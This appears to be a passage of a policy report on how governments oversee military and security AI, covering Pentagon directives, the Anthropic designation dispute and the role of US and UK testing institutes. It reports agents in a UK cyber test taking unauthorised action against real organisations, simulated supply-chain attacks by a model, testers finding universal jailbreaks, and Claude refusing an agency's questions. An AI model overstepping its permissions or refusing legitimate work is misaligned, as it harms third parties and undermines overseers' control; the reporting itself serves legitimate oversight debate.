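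The office that should help these teams had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials thought it unlikely that they would fill the rest during a reorganisation. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) adds that 29 of the 64 tasks were still incomplete in April. The council in which the services discuss such problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because staff were busy with other priorities. During that gap, officials from four parts of the department had difficulties that more collaboration could have eased. The Pentagon agreed to give the council clearer duties and to deal with the staffing problem, but it had done neither by 22 October.

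Until August 2025, the AI office reported directly to the deputy secretary. It now reports to a lower-ranking official, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Under Directive 3000.09, he also oversees the standards for developmental testing and helps decide which autonomous weapons enter development. Because one official oversees both adoption and testing, an outside tester would be more useful than if the two had separate chiefs.

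### The pressure to move faster

In a speech at SpaceX in January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth said the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not behave quite as its makers intend. The argument has some force in war, since soldiers can die for lack of a system that is still being tested. But it does not distinguish between kinds of delay, and a week spent collecting a second set of signatures is easier to give up than a week spent finding out why a drone attacked the wrong vehicle.

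A memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September sets out faster approval for equipment that stops hostile drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish their weapon reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need, and commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, which is close to a duty to respond but applies only to refusals.

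The memo may also give outside testers some influence. If another federal agency has already cleared a component or produced a test result, officials must use that agency's documentation to speed up approval, so a favourable result from the US center could in principle save weeks. But the memo does not require officials to stop and reconsider after an unfavourable result, and the center does not specialise in anti-drone equipment.

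Two days later Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which is to lead to a military command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a small central office that will work out a new way of buying autonomous systems, with rapid testing and fielding. A Senate bill would set up a similar command and let it run its own operational tests, so the people who want a weapon would also judge whether it works.

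In April the Pentagon also approved a revised targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg saw the document, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries its report. The doctrine says that humans initiate actions in current systems, and it anticipates systems in which AI initiates them while humans monitor. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing present systems, so the statement does not contradict what the doctrine anticipates for future ones.

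### The British approach

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its own directive on dependable AI, Joint Service Publication 936, in November 2024. It is broader in scope than Directive 3000.09 because it covers AI across the ministry's work, including systems that are not weapons. The main parts of the ministry appoint senior officers responsible for AI. Project teams assess ethical, safety and legal risks, and riskier projects need more senior approval. Lawyers also review every new weapon under Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges Britain to check whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use.

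The responsible officers work for the ministry, as their American counterparts do for the Pentagon. The UK institute's findings could reach a project team through its work with Dstl, but that work gives the institute no announced role in approvals.

An outside institute could still contribute at every step. The table uses the American process. Neither Directive 3000.09 nor the June 2026 memorandum requires the Pentagon to ask the US center for any of these contributions.

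| Step | Who acts in the Pentagon | What an institute could add |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The service or agency that wants the system | Known weaknesses of current models, so that the requirement deals with them |
| Purchase | The service or agency and its contract officials | A comparison of rival models on the same test |
| Testing | The service or agency, under department-wide standards | New ways of attacking the model, and a check on the test design |
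| Legal review | Pentagon lawyers | Evidence of how often and in what situations the model makes mistakes |
| Approval | Three senior officials for most autonomous weapons; normally the service or agency for other AI | A written opinion before anyone signs |
| Fielding | Commanders | A warning when an update changes how the model behaves |

The help might matter most in testing. In a December 2025 review, GAO found that the Pentagon's test policies did not fully follow good practice in product development, such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly as a design changes. The policies for software and urgent purchases included some of these practices, but those for other programmes largely lacked them.

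### Where civilian AI rules stop

Civilian rules on AI mostly do not apply to national security. Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private contractor. It also leaves national security to the member states.

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If an army lends its image-recognition system to the police to investigate ordinary crime, the Act applies to the system, according to its preamble. The Act also covers police AI in general, treating many uses as high-risk and restricting live facial recognition in public places. A French or German interior ministry therefore has to obey the Act when it uses AI to investigate burglaries, but can fall outside it when its intelligence service uses AI to find spies. The AI Office also keeps its powers over a general-purpose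 model on the European market, even if an army is one of the customers.

The American rules make a similar division. In memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, the White House budget office requires civilian agencies to take extra care with "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system and assess its likely effects before using it, then monitor it and train the staff who operate it. The agency's own chief AI officer can waive these requirements in particular cases.

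M-25-21 does not apply to national security systems. American law defines these to include systems for intelligence, weapons and the command of troops, but not routine administration such as payroll. The memo therefore covers a Pentagon chatbot that answers questions about holiday pay, but not a model that helps plan an air strike. Security agencies set the rules for the air-strike model themselves, even though it can do more harm.

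There is a good reason for exemptions of this kind. Civilian rules often require agencies to publish what they use and let affected people appeal, and an army can hardly do either with a targeting system. But testers with security clearances can check such systems in private, so the need for secrecy doesn't justify leaving the checks solely to the ministry that wants the system.

### The memoranda of October 2024 and June 2026

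American national security policy gave the institute a written role for about a year and a half. President Biden's memorandum of October 2024 made it the government's main point of contact with AI developers for voluntary testing before and after release. The institute was to test at least two frontier models within 180 days and to lead unclassified tests of cyber, biological and chemical risks and of models' ability to act on their own. The energy department led testing for nuclear risks, and the NSA led classified cyber tests.

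The institute also had to report its main findings to the president at least once a year. If any agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute would normally tell the developer and recommend what to do about it.

These duties covered the companies' models, not the Pentagon's use of them. A separate framework, issued with the memorandum, listed the uses of AI that national security agencies were to avoid and those that needed testing and a risk assessment, which the agencies were to do themselves. Even at its strongest, the institute could tell the president that a model was dangerous but had no formal part in the Pentagon's decision to use it.

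On 5 June 2026, Trump replaced all this with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". Its 15 addressees include the secretaries of state, the treasury, defence, energy and homeland security, but not the commerce secretary. The US center, NIST and the Department of Commerce do not appear anywhere in the memorandum, including the section on AI threats that the Hindustan Times described.

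| Task | October 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with AI companies | The institute, for voluntary model testing | Defence, energy, intelligence and the NSA, for securing AI technology, which can include joint red-teaming |
| Test methods | The institute for unclassified tests; NSA and energy department for classified ones | The defense secretary, through the NSA, and the director of national intelligence |
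| Review of test methods or findings | The president receives the institute's findings | The president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director review the methods |
| Rules for the agencies' own use | A framework with banned uses and minimum safeguards | A new policy from the budget office and a committee on national security systems |

The rows do not match exactly because the two documents have different aims. Biden's memorandum was meant to find out what private models could do, whereas Trump's is mainly meant to get those models to soldiers and intelligence officers "without delay". The center can keep testing models under its voluntary agreements, which do not depend on either document. It can also contribute to the new test methods through Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, who reviews them and reportedly helps direct the center. But it no longer has a written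 right to report to the president.

The new memorandum still requires AI to be reliable and controllable, orders testing, and holds commanders and agency heads accountable for respecting civil liberties. The policy on national security systems should also follow the civilian rules in M-25-21 as far as "appropriate". EPIC, a privacy campaign group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum affirms constitutional rights in words only. That may be too harsh, but the memorandum leaves nearly every safeguard to agencies that have orders to move quickly. Much will depend on the policies those agencies write and on a classified annex.

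### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A supplier can also try to set conditions on military use. Anthropic did so in 2026, in a dispute that began when the Pentagon wanted to use its Claude models for "all lawful uses". MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that the company objected to two possible uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

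The disagreement followed from a general policy. Hegseth had ordered new terms for AI vendors on 9 January, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Under the strategy issued that month, according to GAO, the department was to use models without company policies that might limit lawful military applications.

When talks broke down, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Congress created that power to let agencies keep untrustworthy suppliers out of government systems. Hegseth signed the formal decision four days later, on 3 March, under two laws. Besides affecting the Pentagon's own contracts with Anthropic, the decision let the government stop other contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

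Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court. In August a federal court in California rejected the designation made under defence procurement law. The court found that the law did not allow it and that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

In the second case, however, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act on 25 September, by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains the reasoning. The judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and, because national security was involved, read unclear parts of the law in the government's favour. Claude had refused to answer researchers'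 questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The court found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to because they apply different laws. The appeals court did not dispute that Anthropic had acted without bad motives, but held that the law before it, unlike the other, does not require bad motives. The dissenting judge thought that it did. The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, but the majority considered it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates.

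In October, seventeen former national security officials who had served under presidents of both parties asked the court to reconsider. They argued that the Pentagon had announced its decision first and found reasons afterwards, and warned that AI companies would avoid adopting safeguards if any safeguard the department disliked could lead to a designation. On 18 November, the administration urged the full appeals court not to rehear the case (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The September ruling was then still in force, so contractors who rely on Claude remained at legal risk despite Anthropic's victory in California.

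The Pentagon's concern about control is fair. A commander needs to know before a battle whether a tool will work, and few people would want a company's staff to decide that during the fighting. NSPM-11 addresses this concern with a general rule that contracts must prevent any company from disabling or secretly changing an AI system that troops depend on. But the Pentagon could have solved the problem by buying from another company. The designation went further by also putting pressure on Anthropic's other customers.

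According to published accounts, the US center played no part in the dispute, and the only reported connection is that some officials linked the dismissal of its director in April to the quarrel. The center could have measured how often Claude refuses legitimate military requests and examined whether Anthropic could change the government version without anyone noticing. Both questions mattered in court, where the judges had to rely on the two sides' accounts. A testing body could not have settled whether the armed forces should use AI for mass surveillance, because that is not a technical question.

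With no law on the matter, a department and its supplier set the conditions on military AI in a contract negotiation. Congress could set them instead. A Senate committee has approved detailed rules on autonomous weapons and military AI. In the House version, lawmakers ask the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates Directive 3000.09, but give it more discretion.

### Facial recognition in the British police

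Interior ministries use AI on their own citizens, usually with less secrecy than an army needs. British police use facial recognition to search the Police National Database, which the Home Office is responsible for. An officer uploads a picture, perhaps from a shop's security camera, and an algorithm returns photographs of people who look similar. An officer then decides whether any of them is the right person.

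The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's state measurement laboratory, tested the algorithm for the Home Office, and its results were published in December 2025. Some searches were for people who were not in the test database, so any match was an error. At one setting, the algorithm returned a false match in 0.04 percent of these searches for white people, 4 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people. For Black women the figure was 9.9 percent.

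Police leaders had known of the problem for more than a year. The Guardian and Liberty Investigates reported that police leaders raised the algorithm's threshold in 2024 so that it returned only closer matches, which reduced the bias. But the share of searches producing a possible match fell from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and police leaders reversed the change a month later. The Home Office said in December 2025 that it had bought a new algorithm, which had shown no statistically significant bias in independent tests.

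The laboratory did competent, independent work and found a serious fault. It could not make the police act on the finding, because the people who wanted more matches also chose the threshold. A duty to respond would have obliged them to explain in writing, at the time, why more leads justified more false matches for Black and Asian people, though it would not have stopped them from going back to the old setting.

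The UK institute's remit did not cover this system. The algorithm is a specialised tool for comparing faces, not an advanced general-purpose model, and ministers had already excluded bias from the topics the institute works on. The institute could become relevant if the police start to use language models to summarise evidence or suggest suspects, but the police or the Home Office would still have to invite it.

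Agencies also learn little from one another's purchases. GAO studied 13 AI acquisitions at four American agencies, including the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, which covers much of what an interior ministry does elsewhere. It recommended that all four require officials to systematically collect lessons from AI purchases and share them, and all four agreed.

### Why ministries want to do their own checking

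Ministries have good arguments for testing their own systems. A drone's software may recognise tanks in a laboratory but fail in dust, at night or when the enemy covers them with branches. Soldiers know these conditions, which are unfamiliar to most AI researchers. Directive 3000.09 also covers whether operators understand the controls and have had enough training, which nobody can judge from the model alone.

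Secrecy is another reason to restrict outsiders' role in testing, since a list of the situations in which a weapon fails would be very useful to an enemy, and every additional reader makes a leak more likely. The US center can test in classified facilities, so secrecy is a reason to limit how many outsiders take part but not to exclude them altogether.

The ministries' best argument against requiring an institute's agreement to each deployment is that it would blur responsibility. If a system kills the wrong people, the public should be able to find out who approved it. At present, the armed forces cannot claim that a civilian tester cleared the weapon. If the institute's agreement were required, a general could blame the institute for a failure, and the institute could blame the general for using the system badly. This risk is much smaller if the institute only gives advice, particularly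 if an official who rejects it has to sign a statement of the reasons.

Institutes also lack the capacity to check every use of AI. If the US center spent its whole $10 million budget on the Pentagon's 378 uses of AI, it would have about $26,000 for each. It could do far more good by testing the few commercial models that many military systems may come to share, because it already knows those models well and a weakness in one could appear in dozens of systems.

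A ministry's operational knowledge matters most for weapons, where the Pentagon has long experience and a strict procedure under Directive 3000.09. It matters less when an office adopts a general language model to save time. The ministry has less expertise in these models than the institute, the directive does not cover this use, and the Pentagon's own oversight team had three people in February.

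## Classified findings and the right to publish

An institute that cannot compel anyone can still publish its findings. If it privately tells a ministry that a model is unsafe and the ministry ignores the advice, the matter normally ends there. But if it puts the finding on its website, a member of parliament can ask the minister about it, a hospital can choose another supplier, and a newspaper can ask the developer what it has fixed, all without the ministry's consent.

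In April 2026 Anthropic announced its Mythos model but did not release it to the public, because it feared that the model could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. The UK institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article reprinted by The Indian Express, reports that the institute published its findings six days after the announcement. On 15 April the ministers Kendall and Jarvis warned business leaders in *AI cyber threats* (2026) that new models could do hacking work that used to require rare expertise. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) paired the warning with the institute's finding that Mythos was substantially better at attacking computer systems than any model it had previously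 tested. That finding gave companies that were delaying software updates a specific reason to install them sooner.

Testers can also use publication to disclose what they could not check. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 that month, the UK institute reported that the model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours. Its testers also found a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safeguards, in six hours. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but the institute disclosed that it could not verify the final safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. Without the disclosure, customers might have taken the government test as approval.

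### How a finding stays secret

Officials classify information when they judge that its release would damage national security. Only people with a security clearance and a need for the information may then read it, and a tester who publishes it can lose their job or go to prison. If an intelligence agency lends an institute a secret list of weaknesses in military networks, any report that draws on the list will normally be secret too. Scores on the classified cyber benchmark that President Trump ordered in June 2026 will probably be secret for the same reason.

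A superior can also stop a report that contains no secrets. Government bodies usually have senior officials clear a text before publication, and these officials can reject it, ask for changes or not reply. A two-month delay may be enough to make the report outdated, because the company may have replaced the model by then.

Companies that lend unreleased models to an institute expect it to protect their trade secrets, and they can refuse further access if it does not. By about January 2026, the UK institute had published detailed evaluations of only two named models, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. It had also reported on 22 models without naming them. Testers made 1.8 million attempts to get these models to misbehave, recorded more than 62,000 harmful behaviours and got past the safeguards of every model. The institute may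 have withheld the names to keep the companies' trust, or to avoid pointing attackers to the weakest model. Either way, a bank choosing between two suppliers cannot tell from these results whose model is less secure.

### The halt in Washington

Before June 2026, the US center had published evaluations of American and Chinese models and research on how attackers hijack AI agents. It presumably kept its results on unreleased models confidential.

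About a week after Trump signed the June order, it became known that the center had stopped publishing its model assessments. Unnamed sources in the Hindustan Times article said the halt would last while the government put the order into effect. The White House had also made the center take down the announcement of its May agreements with three developers. The center kept testing models and advising other agencies, so only the government still had access to its findings.

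Some officials complained that the order had set up a new group to do what the center was already doing. OpenAI talked with the administration about how to preserve the center's power, and its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the center could do sophisticated testing. David Sacks and other White House advisers worried instead that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models, no matter who ran the tests.

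Senator Ted Budd had already written in support of publication, and in August Congress started asking why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press. By then the official reason for the halt had weakened because the administration had finished designing the new testing system, although officials could still argue that it was not fully running. On 8 November, five months into a halt that officials had tied to a single order, the center had still not resumed publication, and no end to the halt had been announced.

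Companies still publish a little of the center's work, as Scale AI did with the DualChem results in October, but they choose which results to release. Private evaluation firms cannot fully replace the center, because AI developers can limit the firms' access or stop using them.

### The argument for keeping results secret

The administration has not explained the halt in detail, but its concern about models that can carry out cyberattacks supports a serious argument for it. An evaluation published in 2024 described a model that could help a hacker only a little. But if an institute ranked today's models by how well they can hack power stations, criminals could use the ranking to choose a model and foreign spies could use it to decide which one to steal. A description of the tests would show what American agencies look for, and a careful reader could work out what they miss.

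Reports that are harmless separately can also reveal a secret when combined. Suppose the center publishes a finding that a model is mediocre at hacking, and people then learn that the NSA has designated it a covered frontier model. They can infer that the NSA's secret test measures something the center's test does not. Because officials cannot take back a published report, it is reasonable to delay publication while agencies decide how public and classified testing fit together.

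This argument is stronger for detailed results on cyberattacks than for the other material the center stopped publishing. The White House had the announcement about cooperation with three companies taken down, and officials have not explained how it could have helped an attacker. The argument is also weak for open models, which a foreign intelligence service can download and test itself.

Britain has continued to publish similar findings. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute's website featured a comparison of open and closed models on cyber tasks. The Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Anyone abroad can read the British results to learn how capable these models are, so the United States hides little by not publishing its own.

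Secrecy can also make the tests worse. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that earlier methods checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent could make a huge mistake along the way and still pass. Outside researchers can find faults like this only if they can read the institute's methods.

The news agency compared AI testing with car safety testing, in which a US government agency crashes cars into walls and publishes the data. The comparison is weaker for a report on a model's hacking skills, which might help an attacker in a way that crash-test data can't. It fits better for findings about whether an agent does ordinary work reliably, which buyers need and criminals can do little with.

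### What the British publish and hold back

In December 2025 the UK institute published its first Frontier AI Trends Report, which covered two years of testing. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, summarises the results. The best models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from under 9 percent in 2023 to around 50 percent in 2025. Safeguards had also improved, and the time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next.

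The department promised further editions, but said the report was "not intended to make policy recommendations". The lack of recommendations probably makes it easier for a minister to accept an unwelcome report. It also leaves members of parliament to work out what the government should do about the findings.

The AI Security Institute publishes much more than this report. In June 2026 it released some of its evaluation software and a five-language test of whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked.

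The AI Security Institute has also promptly published an embarrassing failure of its own, which suggests that it does not release only flattering findings. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cyber test. The testers had given AI agents a security challenge, with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute published its *Incident Report* with a full technical report on 4 August, a week after the discovery.

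The AI Security Institute says "we cannot publish the full scope of our methods and research objectives" because its work is sensitive. It also works privately with the security agencies. When its staff showed New York Times journalists how they had got a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax, the newspaper agreed not to name the chatbot.

No public rule appears to set out who must approve the institute's texts. The institute is part of a government department, so a minister or senior official can presumably hold a report back. The department itself issued the press release on the trends report, with a statement by the AI minister. In a 2025 letter published by UK Parliament, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, promised to keep both Houses informed about the institute's work, which made the technology secretary the main channel to parliament.

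Members of parliament have found it harder to question the institute than to read its reports. On 7 September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's directors, that it had asked in July for a meeting and had heard nothing definite until that week. The institute published its incident report during those weeks, and MPs could not discuss it with the people who wrote it.

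### The letter to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, though they said they were highly uncertain about this. Their main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems without human involvement. According to The Straits Times, they wrote that it "has come a lot closer in recent months" and that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable models.

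According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine, the directors said that in August Claude did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26 percent of Anthropic's research tasks, up from less than 1 percent in February. They also said that the average OpenAI researcher was directing agents that did almost six working days' worth of work every day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. Neither figure means that AI was developing new models alone, and Anthropic had not seen a fully autonomous case. But if agents write more code than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check it, and a mistake that these systems miss could affect the next generation of models.

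Much of this evidence consists of the companies' own estimates. Companies use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them, so governments may find out late what the models can do. A right to publish is of limited use to an institute that has not seen the model. The directors also listed reasons why progress might slow, including shortages of computing power and training data.

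Press accounts of the letter mention no request for legal powers. Instead, the directors planned to publish draft voluntary standards within weeks on monitoring advanced models, being open about automated research and managing risk. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* explains the subject and the evidence governments would need. It came out on the same day as the letter, so the institute had probably prepared for publication, even though the decision was Burnham's.

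The AI Security Institute (2026) published its four-page letter on 30 November at Burnham's request, and the Prime Minister's Office also put it on the government's website. Burnham had political reasons to want it published. The week before, a cyberattack had forced the work and pensions ministry to take services offline, and Burnham said there was evidence that the attackers had used AI. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* cites a Politico journalist who thought Downing Street needed to show that it had the issue under control. Burnham might have been less willing to publish a letter that criticised the government's own AI plans.

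The government responded with several promises, according to 10 Downing Street. Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI and use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact". It would have four aims:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
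- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of criminals.

Downing Street also pointed to £500 million in the Budget for advanced AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. It offered the institute's expertise to other countries and asked companies to work with the institute on the new standards. None of these measures obliges a developer to hand over a model. An international agreement will also be difficult, since Trump dismissed the need for international guardrails in September, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

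The letter probably influenced the response, but it was not the only cause. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter's date, and the attack on the ministry had already made AI an urgent subject. Publication at least gave MPs a written warning that they can compare with what the government does next.

### Between secrecy and openness

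An institute can publish a summary of secret work without the details that would help an attacker. US officials did something similar after the cryptographic findings of December 2026. The White House cyber office, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint statement. *AI #197*, an issue of thezvi's newsletter, lists it together with a statement from eight technology companies. A network administrator could learn to move quickly to newer standards without learning how to carry out the attack.

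The US center could use the same approach for model tests. It might announce that it had tested a model for three weeks, found a serious weakness in its protections against biological misuse and confirmed that the company had fixed it. That would help buyers and give attackers very little. But readers would have to trust the summary, and an official who wanted to protect a company could remove the most important sentence. An independent reviewer with a security clearance could reduce this risk by comparing the summary with the full report.

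Officials can also brief legislators in secret. Members of the intelligence committees in Congress already receive classified information, and Britain has a parliamentary committee that oversees its intelligence agencies. A congressional committee could ask why the US center stopped publishing and see the unpublished assessments. Legislators could then withhold funding or change the law, but they could not tell voters what they had read. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be stunned to learn how their government secretly interpreted a surveillance law, but he could not explain why. The public learned much of what he meant only from Edward Snowden's leaks two years later.

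Delayed release suits weaknesses that a company can repair. Security researchers often tell a software company about a flaw and publish it after a fixed period, commonly 90 days, even if the company has done nothing. The deadline gives the company time to fix the flaw and a reason to act promptly. An institute could use the same rule for a jailbreak, and extend the delay if a senior official explained in writing why the danger remained. The American halt had no such deadline, so nobody had to justify extending it.

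A fixed delay works less well for open models. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot repair every copy, and the weakness may be just as dangerous after 90 days. The institute could still publish a warning to buyers and keep the method secret for as long as people use the model.

Each of these compromises requires someone to decide what to publish and when. Some advisory bodies in other fields have a legal right to publish, but the US center and the UK institute need their governments' permission.

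## When another government controls access to the models

To test most of the strongest unreleased models, an institute outside the United States needs the company to offer access, usually under a voluntary agreement. In practice, it also needs the US government to let the company share the model abroad. Few people paid attention to this second requirement until June 2026, when the US government openly withheld permission.

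American officials can withhold consent in several ways. The commerce secretary can require an export licence for a model. The White House can ask a company to wait, and the company has good reason to agree if it knows a licence requirement could follow. Under the executive order of June 2026, officials also help choose the "trusted partners" who get a covered frontier model before its release, so they could leave a foreign institute off the list.

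### The June restrictions

Howard Lutnick told Anthropic on 12 June that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 required a licence for "any destination worldwide", according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. He gave no reason for the requirement, but cited laws on civilian technology that an enemy's military could use for intelligence. The wording made no exception for allies, so it covered the UK institute, which a minister told the House of Lords was "one of only a handful of organisations" with access to both models before release, according to Westminster Brief.

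Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it believed officials had learned of a way round Fable's safeguards. It objected that the US government, the UK institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Both this and the claim in the Lords that the institute had got past the safeguards can be true, because a jailbreak can work for a few requests without unlocking everything the model can do.

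The report that alarmed officials came from Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable to find software flaws. Anthropic later tested several weaker models and found they could identify the same flaws. According to Anthropic, the US center tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were very strong.

American organizations regained access first. On 26 June the US government approved Mythos 5 for a group of them, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on Mythos access for foreign partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for sharing powerful models with selected cyber defenders. So even without a licence requirement, Anthropic did not decide alone who abroad could have the model. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, DW reported.

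The UK's AI Security Institute had access to Mythos 5 by late July, when the model took part in the test that ended in unauthorised attacks on real organisations. The institute published an analysis of the model's behaviour in October.

### The September request

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and did not give it to the UK institute. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Some British officials suspected, without proof, that the US government had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a summary of a Financial Times report. The summary adds that in August the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to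 new models.

The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes a letter to a parliamentary committee in which Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's directors, wrote that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He gave no reason. He pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and wrote that it could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps".

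That defence was partly right. The institute still had some early access, and on 28 September it published a finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. An institute without early access can still test a model once the company releases it to the public. But Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 only to approved organisations, so the institute could not sign up to use it after launch.

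On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK institute until the US government had reviewed them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, then run by Sean Cairncross. A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners, and this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". If so, either the US review of GPT-6 Astra ended early enough for the UK institute to test the model before release, or OpenAI did not follow the policy.

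The official's argument is reasonable up to a point. A model that can break into American networks is most dangerous before their owners have repaired them, and each additional body that holds a copy is another place it could be stolen from. The UK institute's accident in July gave American officials a further reason for caution. However, British and American hospitals and banks use much of the same software, so delaying British testers may also delay British defenders. And if the American review ends a few days before the launch, the institute has little time to find a fault that American testers missed.

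### What ministers confirmed

On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that the institute was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". He said the government had spent weeks working with the US government and the AI companies to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The talks took place at the United Nations in New York and at a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* cites a Telegraph report that the White House reversed its position after Narayan lobbied it.

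The only model Narayan named in the announcement is from Google, but the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so the example does not show whether those two companies were again giving the institute unreleased models. This is hard to check because the government normally refuses to give "a running commentary" on which models the institute is testing, as Narayan told parliament in an answer Parallel Parliament published in January.

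| Claim | Who supports it | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The institute did not have Mythos 5.1 at its release | De Zoete, in the September letter | Whether the US government asked Anthropic to withhold it |
| The White House asked two companies to hold back new models | A US official, speaking anonymously to Politico; a British official, to Bloomberg | The exact terms, and how long a review would take |
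| Britain negotiated with the US government over access | Narayan, on the record | What either side promised |
| The institute is testing the latest models | Narayan, on the record | Whether they include new OpenAI and Anthropic models |
| The White House changed its position | The Telegraph | Whether the change is permanent |

The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed any wider loss of access. Asked about it, Narayan said he was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models, but that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". In November Anthropic launched Mythos 5.2 for vetted organisations. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, these no longer have to be American, but the document does not mention the UK institute.

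### The international network

Institutes share much of what they know about testing through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and the change of name moved the emphasis from safety to measurement. Its ten original members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

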